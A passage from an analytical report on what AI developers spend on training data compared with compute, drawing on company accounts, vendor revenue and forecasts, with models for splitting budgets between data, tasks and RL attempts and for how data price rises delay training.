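| Unassigned as a share of expenses (derived) | 27% | 15% |

The unassigned part includes any data that the companies bought and booked separately, so such purchases made up at most 27% of MiniMax's expenses and 15% of Z.ai's. The true shares must be lower, because the unassigned part also includes costs such as advertising, rent and legal fees. If data accounted for a quarter of it, the shares would be about 7% and 4%.

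The MiniMax cap is slightly uncertain. Denain and Wu give the company's R&D compute as $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, less than the $142 million Epoch AI gives for nine of those months. If the $142 million covers a full year, MiniMax spent less than that on computing in the nine months, and the unassigned part was larger than $86 million.

Some data spending also falls outside these caps. Pay for employees who write or check examples counts as staff spending, and the cost of generating synthetic data counts as R&D compute. A company may also record a long licence as an asset and spread its cost, so a $30 million payment for three years of access appears as a $10 million expense each year. Data spending in a prospectus may therefore appear in the notes on intangible assets and purchase commitments as well as in those on research expenses.

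The method is weaker for larger developers, whose published breakdowns are less detailed. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, based on press reports of the company's projections. R&D compute accounted for $4.1 billion and serving customers for $2.7 billion. The remaining $2.9 billion, or 30%, includes all salaries, so it is a poor guide to data spending.

Anthropic has also grown too fast for its 2025 data share to be much use now. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, ahead of its stock sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. The revenue and margin imply costs of about $15 billion for the quarter (derived), 50% more than in all of 2025.

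OpenAI's audited accounts give firmer totals. Zitron reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft. He believes the Microsoft payments were mostly for training models. The remaining $8.59 billion had to cover researchers' pay, other suppliers and any data that OpenAI booked under research. Data was therefore at most 45% of R&D expense, but that limit is too high to be much help.

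### Sellers' accounts

Vendors' revenue better indicates how much developers spend. The Information reported gross revenue of $614 million for Mercor in the first half of 2026. Of that, 91%, or about $559 million, came from model developers (derived). Gross revenue is the right measure because it includes the contractors' pay that passes through Mercor. A vendor that reported only its commission would look much smaller for the same work.

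Annualised revenue is easier to misread because it is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. 茄子 reports that Mercor's annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June and that the company expected it to reach $2.8 billion by December. If monthly revenue rises steadily between those months, Mercor will take in about $1.85 billion in 2026, including $1.7 billion from model developers (derived).

茄子 also describes Mercor's first-half revenue as 70% higher than a year earlier, but The Information's original report compares it with revenue for all of 2025. That puts Mercor's 2025 revenue at about $361 million (derived). An analyst who used 茄子's comparison would attribute that amount to the first half of 2025 alone and so overstate the full year's revenue.

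2024 is the best year for adding vendors' revenue together, because figures have been reported for both Scale and Surge. Scale took in about $870 million, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. Surge took in about $1.2 billion, according to a Forbes figure in Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) ("The Hidden World of Large-Model Data"), which brings the total to about $2.07 billion. Scale expected its sales to more than double to $2 billion in 2025, but that forecast is not a reliable estimate of its actual sales, because OpenAI and Google cut back their work with Scale after Meta bought a stake in it.

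That total needs several corrections before it can stand for developers' spending:

- Some customers aren't model developers. If 9% of Scale's and Surge's sales went to other customers, as at Mercor, the total falls to $1.9 billion. The share will probably grow. Foody says that large companies outside AI now buy Mercor's services, and 茄子 reports that Mercor expects less than a third of its revenue to come from foundation-model companies by 2030.
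- Subcontracting can make the same money appear more than once. If a lab pays one vendor $10 million, and that vendor pays a second $6 million, which pays a third $3 million, the three report $19 million of revenue between them. Only the lab's $10 million counts. Z Finance describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed through so many subcontractors that the price at the bottom was 1.5–3 yuan an item.
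- Takeovers can have a similar effect. Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs RL environments, in July 2026. Adding Deeptune's sales to a Mercor total that already includes them would count them twice.
- Some money returns to the labs. Mercor spends heavily on running AI models, and any fees it pays to its own customers reduce what they spend on data overall.

Revenue from selling one dataset to five labs needs no such correction, because each lab pays for its copy. But outsiders can find it hard to detect false revenue. Z Finance mentions a data company that counted gambling turnover as sales.

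Vendors' revenue also leaves out licences. The publisher and Reddit deals with reported prices add up to about $190 million a year, much of it for the right to display content. Including the reported payments to Wiley, Informa and Shutterstock would bring the total to roughly $400 million, although those payments were made in different years (derived). Adding that to $1.9 billion of vendor revenue gives about $2.3 billion, without adjusting for smaller vendors or subcontracting.

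A lawsuit can change a developer's total much more than an ordinary licence does. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books equals 37% of what it spent on R&D compute in 2025. This payment is better shown separately because it covered several years of conduct and may never recur.

### The Chinese estimate

EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. Two entrepreneurs told Forbes they had heard the figure from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, so it is third-hand. It covers data labelling in general, with no separate amount for RL environments.

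Mercor can account for only a small part of the $500 million. About 2% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from China, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026). Applying that share to revenue for the first half of the year gives $12 million, or about $25 million a year (derived). Other American vendors would have to sell the remaining $475 million. This is possible, since the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine companies, including Surge, to work for Chinese labs, according to EconoTimes.

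The Forbes estimate is harder to reconcile with Z Finance's figure for the whole Chinese market. Z Finance puts the country's core budget for high-end data at over 1 billion and up to 2 billion yuan, or about $150–295 million. If both figures cover the same kind of data, the labs can't be spending $500 million with American companies alone. The Forbes figure may include simpler labelling work, or Z Finance may have left out purchases abroad.

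Company accounts don't confirm or rule out the $500 million figure either. Split evenly, it would come to $83 million a year for each of the six labs. At their 2025 rates, MiniMax and Z.ai have unassigned expenses of $115 million and $96 million a year, so either could have spent $83 million only if nearly all the other expenses in that category were small. Larger companies such as Tencent and ByteDance could spend far more than the average. Until a vendor or lab discloses more, $500 million is better treated as the top of a range than as its middle.

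Nor should anyone add the $500 million to the vendors' worldwide revenue. Surge's and Mercor's totals already include their Chinese customers.

### OpenAI's forecasts

PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says the company expects its spending on training data to fall from $500 million "this year" to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. The article suggests OpenAI might be moving towards training on AI-generated data.

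"This year" was actually 2024. The forecast of a $14 billion loss comes from *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* (Weinberg, 2024), published in The Information on 9 October 2024. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position*, published the same month, lists the $500 million among OpenAI's costs for 2024, alongside $3 billion for training, $2 billion for running models and $700 million for salaries. PC Gamer also dates OpenAI's $4 billion of revenue to 2025, a year later than TheWrap does.

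A later forecast shows an increase instead. ForkLog's *Office AI*, which draws on a report by The Information about AI "co-workers", says that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030. The two forecasts may not cover the same things. If the 2024 forecast counted only purchased datasets and licences, OpenAI could expect that bill to fall while it spent more on experts. But $8 billion is 40 times the $200 million in the 2024 forecast, so the earlier forecast doesn't show that OpenAI expects its total data costs to fall.

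OpenAI's computing forecasts rose as well. In October 2024, the company expected to spend $10 billion on training in 2026, plus $5 billion on research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*. Its 2026 training forecast has since risen to $32 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. The next table compares the newer data forecast with the newer computing figures. It assumes data spending grows at a constant rate from $1 billion in 2025 to $8 billion in 2030, or about 52% a year.

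| Year | Data spending | Computing | Data as a percentage of computing (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion (reported plan) | $10.6 billion paid to Microsoft for R&D | 9% |
| 2026 | $1.5 billion (derived) | $32 billion for training | 5% |
| 2027 | $2.3 billion (derived) | About $65 billion for training | 4% |
| 2028 | $3.5 billion (derived) | $121 billion for AI research | 3% |

The 2028 computing figure is from OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic’s Finances Ahead of Their IPOs*. By these figures, OpenAI's data spending grows rapidly in dollars but falls to a third of its earlier level relative to computing spending. I would not rely on the exact percentages, because the definition of computing varies from row to row and OpenAI may have raised its data forecast since 2025, as it did its computing forecast. Even if it doubled the data forecast, the 2028 ratio would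 be only about 6%.

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic's leaders discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year, according to Shafaq News, which cites TechCrunch. ForkLog puts the amount at "up to" $1 billion and calls it a rumour. The discussions don't establish that Anthropic spent the money. For scale, $1 billion would be almost three times Mercor's revenue from all its customers in 2025. It would equal 24% of Anthropic's R&D compute spending for 2025, but less than 2% of its total costs at the third-quarter 2026 rate (derived).

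### Does human data cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang argue that data labelling probably costs more than the computing used to train leading models. They added up estimated 2024 revenue for the main data-labelling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. The total was about 3.1 times the combined reported computing costs of training leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

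The computing total covers only final training runs, according to a footnote. The labelling total also includes data that labs bought for experiments, tests and models they never released, as well as sales to customers that don't build models. None of the six models named is Google's, although Google was a customer of Scale.

Final runs are a small part of R&D compute. Denain and Wu compared each company's reported spending over a year with the estimated cost of the final runs for models released in a period starting one quarter later. They used this lag because developers pay for computing months before a release. Final runs came to 9.6% of R&D compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

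The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose final training run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share is 12.2%, which is probably too low because the company's R&D compute still includes the experiments for those models. Z.ai's share may be too high because its reported spending excludes hardware it owns.

These shares can convert Zhu and Kang's ratio to a broader budget:

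data ÷ R&D compute = 3.1 × final runs as a share of R&D compute

Human data would cost 30 cents for every dollar of R&D compute at OpenAI's share and 70 cents at MiniMax's (derived), and probably less, because the labelling total includes unrelated sales. A simpler check leads to the same conclusion. Scale and Surge together took in $2.07 billion in 2024, while OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on R&D compute.

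The table uses OpenAI's own figures for 2024. It shows the $500 million the company expected to spend on data as a share of each of five company budgets.

| Budget, 2024 | Amount | Data spending as a percentage of it (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | About $480 million | 104% |
| Training costs in OpenAI's projections | $3 billion | 17% |
| R&D compute | About $5 billion | 10% |
| Audited R&D expense | $7.81 billion | 6% |
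| Total costs and expenses | $12.48 billion | 4% |

OpenAI's data therefore cost about as much as its final training runs and a tenth as much as its R&D compute. The $5 billion figure for R&D compute is an estimate. According to Epoch AI, the press reports behind it gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. If the total were $4 billion, data spending would be 12.5% of R&D compute instead of 10%. The $500 million figure for data was also a projection, but OpenAI made it when most of the year had passed.

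Zhu and Kang also expected data costs to keep growing faster than computing costs. They report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.3 for computing, and attribute most of that growth to Mercor, whose annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million. But an extra $99 million can't have multiplied a total of more than $870 million by 88. The figure looks more like an average of the companies' growth rates, which gives a tiny company as much weight as a large one.

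OpenAI's spending doesn't fit their prediction either. If it carried out its plan for 2025, its data spending doubled to $1 billion, while its audited R&D expense grew about 2.5-fold. Data would then have fallen from 6.4% of R&D expense to 5.2% (derived). Vendor figures for 2026 are too incomplete for a full total, but even if Mercor had only a fifth of the market, model developers would be paying vendors about $8.5 billion, or 27% of what OpenAI alone plans to spend on training this year.

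In both of Zhu and Kang's case studies, the data share depends on which computing cost the data is compared with. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, cost about $500,000 in computing to train and used around 140,000 samples for reinforcement learning. At an assumed $100 a sample, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times the computing. The same $14 million is about 10% of MiniMax's $142 million in R&D computing costs, but that computing also supported other models with data costs of their own.

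The result also depends on the assumed price. Data for MiniMax-M1 would cost more than the computing only if the average sample cost over $3.57 (derived). An expert-written problem costs far more than that, but a problem taken from a public collection and checked by software could cost less. For SkyRL-SQL, a small model that writes database queries, Zhu and Kang compare $60,000 for 600 annotations with $360 of computing. The data would cost more than the computing at any price above 60 cents per annotation.

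For a small team that copies a published method, it makes sense to compare data spending with the cost of the final training run, because somebody else has already paid for most of the experiments. Such a team may well spend more on data than on computing if it has to commission the data from experts. A frontier lab pays for its own experiments, so the better comparison is with its spending on R&D compute. On that comparison, data costs less, according to the available figures.

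## Deciding how much data to buy for a given amount of compute

A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between data and compute. In pretraining, the developer can spend more on new text, a larger model, or extra passes over text it already has. In RL, it can buy more tasks or pay for more attempts at each one.

### Pretraining with free text

Researchers usually predict the result of pretraining with the Chinchilla formula, named after a model that DeepMind trained in 2022:

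loss = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the formula to many smaller training runs. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of text increases. On a fixed computing budget, doubling the model's size halves the number of tokens it can be trained on.

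The best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the constants. If both exponents are 0.35 and *B* is 2.85 times *A*, the loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). A model with 100 billion parameters would then train on 2 trillion tokens, which cost $1.68 million at 84 cents per million. Developers often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model is cheaper to run once customers use it. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on about 640 tokens per active parameter (derived).

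### When every new token has a price

If the developer has to buy its text, the budget becomes:

budget = cost per operation × 6 × N × tokens processed + price per token × new tokens

An extra new token now costs money twice, once to buy and once to process. An extra parameter adds only to the computing bill. Without repetition, a developer that pays for text should therefore train a larger model on fewer tokens. With the constants above, the best ratio is:

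tokens per parameter = 20 × (computing's share of the budget)^2.86

If data takes half the budget, the ratio falls from 20 to about 2.8.

The table keeps the budget at $1.68 million and compares free text with text at $2 per million tokens, which is slightly more than the lower Pay Per Crawl estimate. The last column assumes the developer can repeat its text, and uses the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues for the value of each pass over it. Avoidable loss is the part of the loss above *E*.

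| | Free text | Paid text, one pass | Paid text, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 205 billion | 115 billion |
| New tokens | 2 trillion | 450 billion | 185 billion |
| Passes | 1 | 1 | About 7 |
| Data's share of the budget | 0% | 54% | 22% |
| Avoidable loss, compared with free text (derived) | – | 23% higher | 8% higher |

Repeating the text offsets most of the harm from having to pay for it, and the model needs to be only slightly larger than with free text. Seven passes is probably too many, though, because the model in the last column has fewer than two new tokens per parameter and the formula has no penalty for memorisation. A real developer would probably buy more text and repeat it less.

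Bryant uses a loss formula with separate penalties for too few parameters, too little training, and too large a model for the amount of unique text. In the best plan, an extra dollar lowers the loss by the same amount whether it is spent on parameters, new tokens or further passes over the data. In an illustrative example with a fixed budget, raising the price of text from zero to a level labelled "licensed corpora" cuts the new tokens from 320 billion to 6.3 billion and raises the number of passes from one to 80. The best model also shrinks, from 5.2 billion parameters to 1.2 billion.

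In that example, licensed text costs only about $1.40 per million tokens at the chip cost assumed above, less than a thousandth of what Amazon pays for New York Times articles. The constants in the memorisation term are also invented, and 80 passes is far more than most experiments on real text support. Whether expensive text favours a larger or a smaller model therefore depends on how quickly the model starts to memorise the text.

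Some developers may be unable to buy more text at any price. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) calculates how much such a developer should spend on computing if it uses all its text once. The most profitable amount grows roughly with the square of the text available, because twice as much text also justifies a model about twice as large. A developer that went from 2 trillion to 4 trillion tokens would therefore want to spend about four times as much on training.

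### The argument for expensive RL tasks

A lab that buys RL tasks can pay experts to build a few carefully, or use software to produce many cheaper ones. Erdil and colleagues, whose company Mechanize sells RL environments, argue that labs should favour quality. In their example, a lab spends $2,400 on computing for each task, at $7.50 per attempt, with 64 attempts in each of five training runs. At that level of spending, they argue, it makes little sense to save money by buying a $100 task that trains the model badly.

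They expect spending per task to rise in proportion to compute spending. In August 2025, when attempts were about a fifth as long, the same calculation gave $480, and they considered it inefficient to pay much less than $500 for a task. They predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars within about a year. Prices in 2026 have mostly been lower than that, at $200–2,000 a task.

Whether a lab should pay more for better tasks depends on how much computing a bad task wastes. Suppose 40% of a cheap supplier's $200 tasks are usable, compared with 80% of an expensive supplier's $1,200 tasks. If the lab spends $2,400 on computing for every task, good or bad, each usable task costs $6,500 from the cheap supplier and $4,500 from the expensive one. If it spends only $100, the costs are $750 and $1,625. In this example, the expensive supplier is the better choice only when computing costs more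 than $800 a task.

A lab can also find many bad tasks before spending much on them. *OriGent* (2026) describes training agents for hardware engineering on screened tasks. An existing model first attempted each candidate four times, and the team kept 2,163 of 8,199, dropping those that the model solved too often and those that neither it nor a second model could solve. Four attempts at $7.50 each cost $30. If the lab in the example screened every task this way and caught all the bad ones, a usable task would cost about $2,980 from the cheap supplier and $3,940 from the expensive one. But four attempts may not reveal a loophole in a grader, so a supplier with reliable graders could still be worth the higher price.

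One reply to Erdil and colleagues is that computing costs much less than they assume. If a long attempt costs $0.10–1 and a lab makes 100–1,000 attempts over an environment's life, the total is $10–1,000. Their example has 320 attempts, which is within that range, so the disagreement is mainly about the cost per attempt. They put it at $7.50, but labs also train on many shorter tasks, and API prices may be three times what the computing costs a lab. According to the same reply, they overstated near-term spending on the average environment, perhaps tenfold. Labs can expand their computing through an established industry, whereas good environments are hard to produce quickly in large numbers.

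### Updating the figures to 2026

The number of attempts per problem can range from a few to hundreds, as Patel and AJ (2025) noted in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*. Erdil and colleagues took their figure of 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but two coding and engineering projects published in late 2026, *OriGent* and *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), used only eight. The second, by researchers at the data vendor Surge AI, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, for about one pass through 1,700 expert-built tasks.

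Even if every attempt had used the maximum of 262,144 tokens, compute would have cost about $31 a task at $15 per million tokens, or $54,000 for the whole run (derived). At an assumed $1,200 each, the tasks would have cost about $2 million, nearly 40 times as much.

| Case | Attempts | Tokens per attempt | Price per million | Uses | Computing per task (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues' forecast | 64 | 500,000 | $15 | 5 | $2,400 |
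| Surge AI's run, at the token limit | 8 | 262,144 | $15 | 1 | $31 |
| The same tasks used in five runs | 8 | 262,144 | $15 | 5 | $157 |
| Very long attempts, without the API markup | 64 | 1 million | $5 | 5 | $1,600 |

Surge AI's model improved on all six external benchmarks. On DeepSWE, which tests the ability to add features to existing software, its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. The company sells tasks like these, so it benefits from showing that a small number of them can improve a large model.

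The run may have needed so few attempts because of its grader. With a simple pass-or-fail score, a task that the model solves 5% of the time would give no learning signal in 66% of groups of eight attempts. Surge AI's grader scored each attempt by the share of hidden checks it passed, so two failed attempts could get different scores. An attempt that broke something that had worked before got no credit. A lab that pays more for a detailed grader may therefore save money on attempts.

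Computing was the limit for the *Rufus-Air* team. It trained its coding agent on about 4,000 tasks and left about 10,000 more unused, because each score required starting an isolated computer and running a set of tests. The tasks came from public collections, so the team had no data costs to weigh against its computing costs.

These projects suggest that $2,400 is too high for a typical task in 2026. A lab could still reach that figure on the hardest tasks, where an attempt can use millions of tokens. Frontier labs do not publish how many attempts they make.

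### A simple optimum for tasks and attempts

The following model is only an illustration. It assumes that:

improvement = T^α × R^β

*T* is the number of tasks and *R* the number of attempts at each. If a task costs *p* and an attempt costs *c*, the budget is:

budget = T × (p + c × R)

The lab gets the most improvement for its money when:

computing's share of the budget = β ÷ α

best R = β × p ÷ ((α − β) × c)

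The formulas work only if α is greater than β. Otherwise the lab would do best to buy a single task and attempt it forever, which shows that the model can't hold for extreme numbers of attempts.

Suppose α is 0.3, β is 0.2 and a task costs $1,200. Each attempt costs $7.50, and the lab repeats it in five training runs, so *c* is $37.50. The best number of attempts per task in each run is 64. Compute then costs $2,400 a task, which is two thirds of the budget and the same amount as in Erdil and colleagues' example. With $3.6 million, the lab can buy 1,000 tasks and the compute to train on them.

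If the price of a task doubles to $2,400, the lab should buy 500 tasks and make 128 attempts at each. Data still takes a third of the budget, and the improvement is only about 7% smaller than at the old price. A lab that kept making 64 attempts at each task could still buy 750 tasks, and its improvement would be only 8% smaller.

The best number of attempts also depends on the cost of computing. If an attempt cost a tenth as much, the lab should make 640 attempts at each $1,200 task, and it would still spend two thirds of its budget on computing. This result comes from the assumption that the lab can always make up for fewer tasks with more attempts.

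### If attempts are a poor substitute for tasks

Extra attempts may add little once the model has learned what it can from a task. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 1 in the formula above, so when the price of tasks doubles, the best number of attempts per task also doubles. At an elasticity of 0.5, that number would rise by only 41%, and at zero it would stay the same.

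The table shows the effect of doubling the task price for the same lab, with its budget still at $3.6 million.

| Elasticity | Tasks bought | Attempts per task | Data's share of the budget (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price rise | 1,000 | 64 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 390 | 181 | 26% |
| 1 | 500 | 128 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 620 | 91 | 41% |
| 0 | 750 | 64 | 50% |

When the price of tasks rises, the lab buys fewer of them. Data's share of the budget still rises if the elasticity is below 1, but it falls if the elasticity is above 1, because the lab then replaces more of the data with computing.

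### Evidence from mathematics

Experiments on mathematics problems suggest that a lab can make up for having fewer problems by reusing them. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of different problems. Using each problem up to 25 times worked about as well as using proportionally more problems once each. At 100 uses, the model overfitted, meaning it learned those problems at the expense of new ones.

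*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also reports predictable gains from more compute without buying new problems. The researchers reused the same 53,000 mathematics problems throughout training, with 16 attempts at each.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, varied the number of attempts per problem directly, in experiments that took about 120,000 chip-hours. The best number rose with the computing budget, then levelled off. It reached 512 with 6,000 fairly easy problems but only 256 with 500 problems, where going to 512 made the model worse on problems it hadn't seen. A lab with few problems therefore can't keep making up for the shortage with more attempts.

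The limit was also lower for hard problems. The model failed many of them almost every time, so extra attempts often produced no learning signal. This matters for buyers because labs usually pay experts to write tasks that their models fail.

### Evidence from agents

The evidence favours substitution less for tasks in which a model uses tools. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of environments, tasks and attempts separately. In their main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems by writing and running code. They started with 256 environments, 10,240 tasks and eight attempts at each task-environment pair they used.

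| Attempts | Success rate on new problems |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25.4% |
| 4 | 28.6% |
| 8 | 30.6% |
| 16 | 31.0% |
| 32 | 31.2% |

Increasing the number of attempts from two to eight raised the success rate by 5.2 points, but going from eight to 32 added only 0.6. Halving the number of tasks lowered the rate by 1.1 points, so even four times as many attempts might not have made up for it. Doubling the number of tasks added just 0.3 points, so at that stage the lab would have gained little from buying either more tasks or more attempts.

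He and colleagues then fitted a curve to each input. Doubling the number of environments removed about 25% of the loss that more environments could remove. The equivalent figures were 16% for tasks and 7% for attempts (derived from the fitted exponents of 0.41, 0.26 and 0.11). The three inputs ranked in the same order in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject they tested.

Their formula adds the effects of the three inputs instead of multiplying them. More attempts can shrink only their own part of the loss, so they cannot fully make up for a shortage of tasks. The researchers also found that adding tasks barely helped when there were too few environments.

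They used these results to choose how to spend a larger computing budget on a 14-billion-parameter model. The formula predicted a success rate of 51.7%, and the model reached 51.3%. Spending nearly all of the same budget on attempts gave 42.9%.

A lab that buys from human vendors can't simply copy the recipe, because its environments cost far more. He and colleagues used models to generate their data, at about $4.10 per environment and 18 cents per task. They calculate that a new environment stops being the best purchase once its full cost exceeds about $40, whereas a simple copy of a website costs $20,000 from a human vendor.

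How the environments differ also matters. Changing only their content, such as the starting data, helped even less than extra attempts. A software engineering test compared 64 variants of one code repository with eight variants of each of eight repositories. Using eight repositories raised the success rate on unfamiliar repositories from 18.0% to 26.1%, with the same number of environments and the same amount of compute.

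Other projects have found similar benefits from variety, with diminishing returns:

- *Agent-World* (2026) reports that going from no training environments to about 2,000 raised the average score on four tests from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500.
- *ToolVerse* (2026) reports that going from 100 environments to 422 raised one tool-use score from 35.0% to 37.5% and another from 27.3% to 32.4%. Nearly all of the second gain came between 200 and 300 environments.
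- *EnvFactory* (2026) reports a larger gain from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. This is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten.

New environments usually bring new tasks, so these three results don't show which of the two caused the gains. To avoid that problem, He and colleagues reused the same tasks while adding environments.

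### What a buyer can do with this

The product formula, with an elasticity of about 1, is a reasonable approximation for mathematics problems within the limits Tan and Cheng found. For agent tasks, which cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each, the experiments suggest an elasticity below 1, at least after about the first eight attempts. With an elasticity below 1, data would take a larger share of a lab's RL budget if the price of these tasks rose. The size of this effect is uncertain because the experiments used models much smaller than frontier models.

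Before cutting its order, a lab can check whether a better mixture of the tasks it already has would improve training. Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on sets of 100–500 puzzles. Sets of mixed difficulty were up to five times as efficient as sets of easy puzzles. In the best case, then, 100 mixed puzzles could be as useful as 500 easy ones, and a buyer could pay up to five times as much for each mixed puzzle. The researchers worked at Snorkel AI, which sells training data. Software generated the puzzles, so the ratio may not hold for expert-written tasks.

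A lab can also test on its own model how well extra attempts at each task substitute for more tasks. Suppose it has 400 tasks and each attempt costs $7.50. It could train one copy of the model on all 400 tasks with 16 attempts at each, and another on a random 200 with 32 attempts at each. Each run would cost $48,000 in compute. If the two copies scored about the same on new tasks, the lab could save money by buying fewer tasks. If the second copy did clearly worse, extra attempts would be a poor substitute, and the difference in scores would help the lab decide how much the other 200 tasks were worth. If the scores were close, the lab would need to repeat both runs.

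## Estimating what rising data prices do to investment and timelines

When data prices rise, a lab with a fixed budget has to train on less data. But frontier developers' budgets multiply from year to year, so they can often still buy everything they planned to, only later.

### Higher prices or bigger orders

growth in spending = growth in price × growth in quantity

Higher data spending constrains a developer only when the price of the same task rises. A developer that spends five times as much to order five times as many tasks is scaling up. Most of the evidence on data markets is about spending, and the longest series is Mercor's annualised revenue. The figures below come from TechCrunch's *Sources: AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*, Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* and, for the forecast, 茄子.

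| Date | Mercor's annualised revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $75 million | Disclosed |
| Autumn 2025 | About $450 million | Reported |
| About March 2026 | $1 billion | Disclosed |
| Mid-2026 | $2 billion | Disclosed |
| December 2026 | $2.8 billion | Reported company forecast |

Mercor's revenue rose about 4.4-fold between autumn 2025 and mid-2026. Over roughly the same period, its average pay rose from $95 to $110 an hour and its gross margin from 27% to 33%. Those two changes would raise the price of an hour's work by 26%, from about $130 to $164, so customers must have bought about three and a half times as many hours (derived). The 26% increase may reflect a change in the mix of professions more than higher pay for the same work.

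Spending on used books has also grown because AI companies are buying more copies. AGI-Signal's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026) ("AI companies are snapping up used books") reports single orders of 1,000 to 1 million copies, and a fivefold rise in booksellers' sales within months. At the $13 a book assumed earlier for buying and scanning, the largest order would cost $13 million.

There are too few price data points to extrapolate from. Mercor's average pay gives two comparable points 13 months apart. For RL tasks there is one survey from early 2026 and one seller's figures from a few months later, and for book licences there is a single price from 2024. The spending series is longer, with about 17 months of actual revenue, but it covers only one vendor, which was winning customers from a rival.

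It is also unclear whether data has become more expensive relative to computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that hourly chip prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. If data takes 5% of a budget and computing the rest, data prices would have to rise almost sevenfold to add as much to the total as that increase in chip prices (derived).

### From a price rise to a delay

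Suppose data takes a share *s* of the budget and its price rises to *m* times the old level. A lab that buys the same quantities of data and computing as before will pay 1 + *s*(*m* − 1) times as much. If its budget grows by a factor of *g* each year, it can afford the larger bill after:

delay in years = ln(1 + s(m − 1)) ÷ ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If data makes up 5% of the budget, doubling its price raises the total cost by 5%. A budget that grows 2.4-fold a year grows by that much in about 20 days.

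The table gives the delay from a doubling of data prices at several rates of budget growth.

| Yearly growth | Basis for the rate | Delay at a 5% data share (derived) | Delay at a 30% data share (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Anthropic's compute spending since 2023 | 13 days | 2.3 months |
| 3-fold | OpenAI's compute spending | 16 days | 2.9 months |
| 2.4-fold | Final training runs, 2016–2024 | 20 days | 3.6 months |
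| 2-fold | OpenAI's training plans for 2026–2028 | 26 days | 4.5 months |
| 1.7-fold | Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 34 days | 5.9 months |
| 1.2-fold | Assumed slowdown | 98 days | 17 months |

For comparison, Anthropic's chief executive announced in November 2026 that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Six weeks is longer than every delay in the 5% column except the last.

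Larger price rises cause longer delays. If budgets grow 2.4-fold a year, a tenfold rise would set a lab back five months if data made up 5% of its budget, and 18 months if data made up 30%. When prices rise repeatedly, each doubling causes a longer delay than the last because data takes up more of the budget. Five doublings in a row would raise data's share from 5% to 63% and put the lab about 13 months behind. The first doubling would account for 20 days of that delay and the fifth for about five months.

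For data that used to be free, the old budget share *s* is zero, so a planner can replace *s*(*m* − 1) with the new cost as a fraction of the old budget. If a court ruling forced a lab with a $10 billion budget to pay $1.5 billion a year for text it now gets for free, the delay would be about 46 days at threefold growth.

These estimates leave out substitution. A lab that can train on the same text repeatedly, or run more attempts at the tasks it already has, may lose less time than the formula implies.

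### How fast budgets grow

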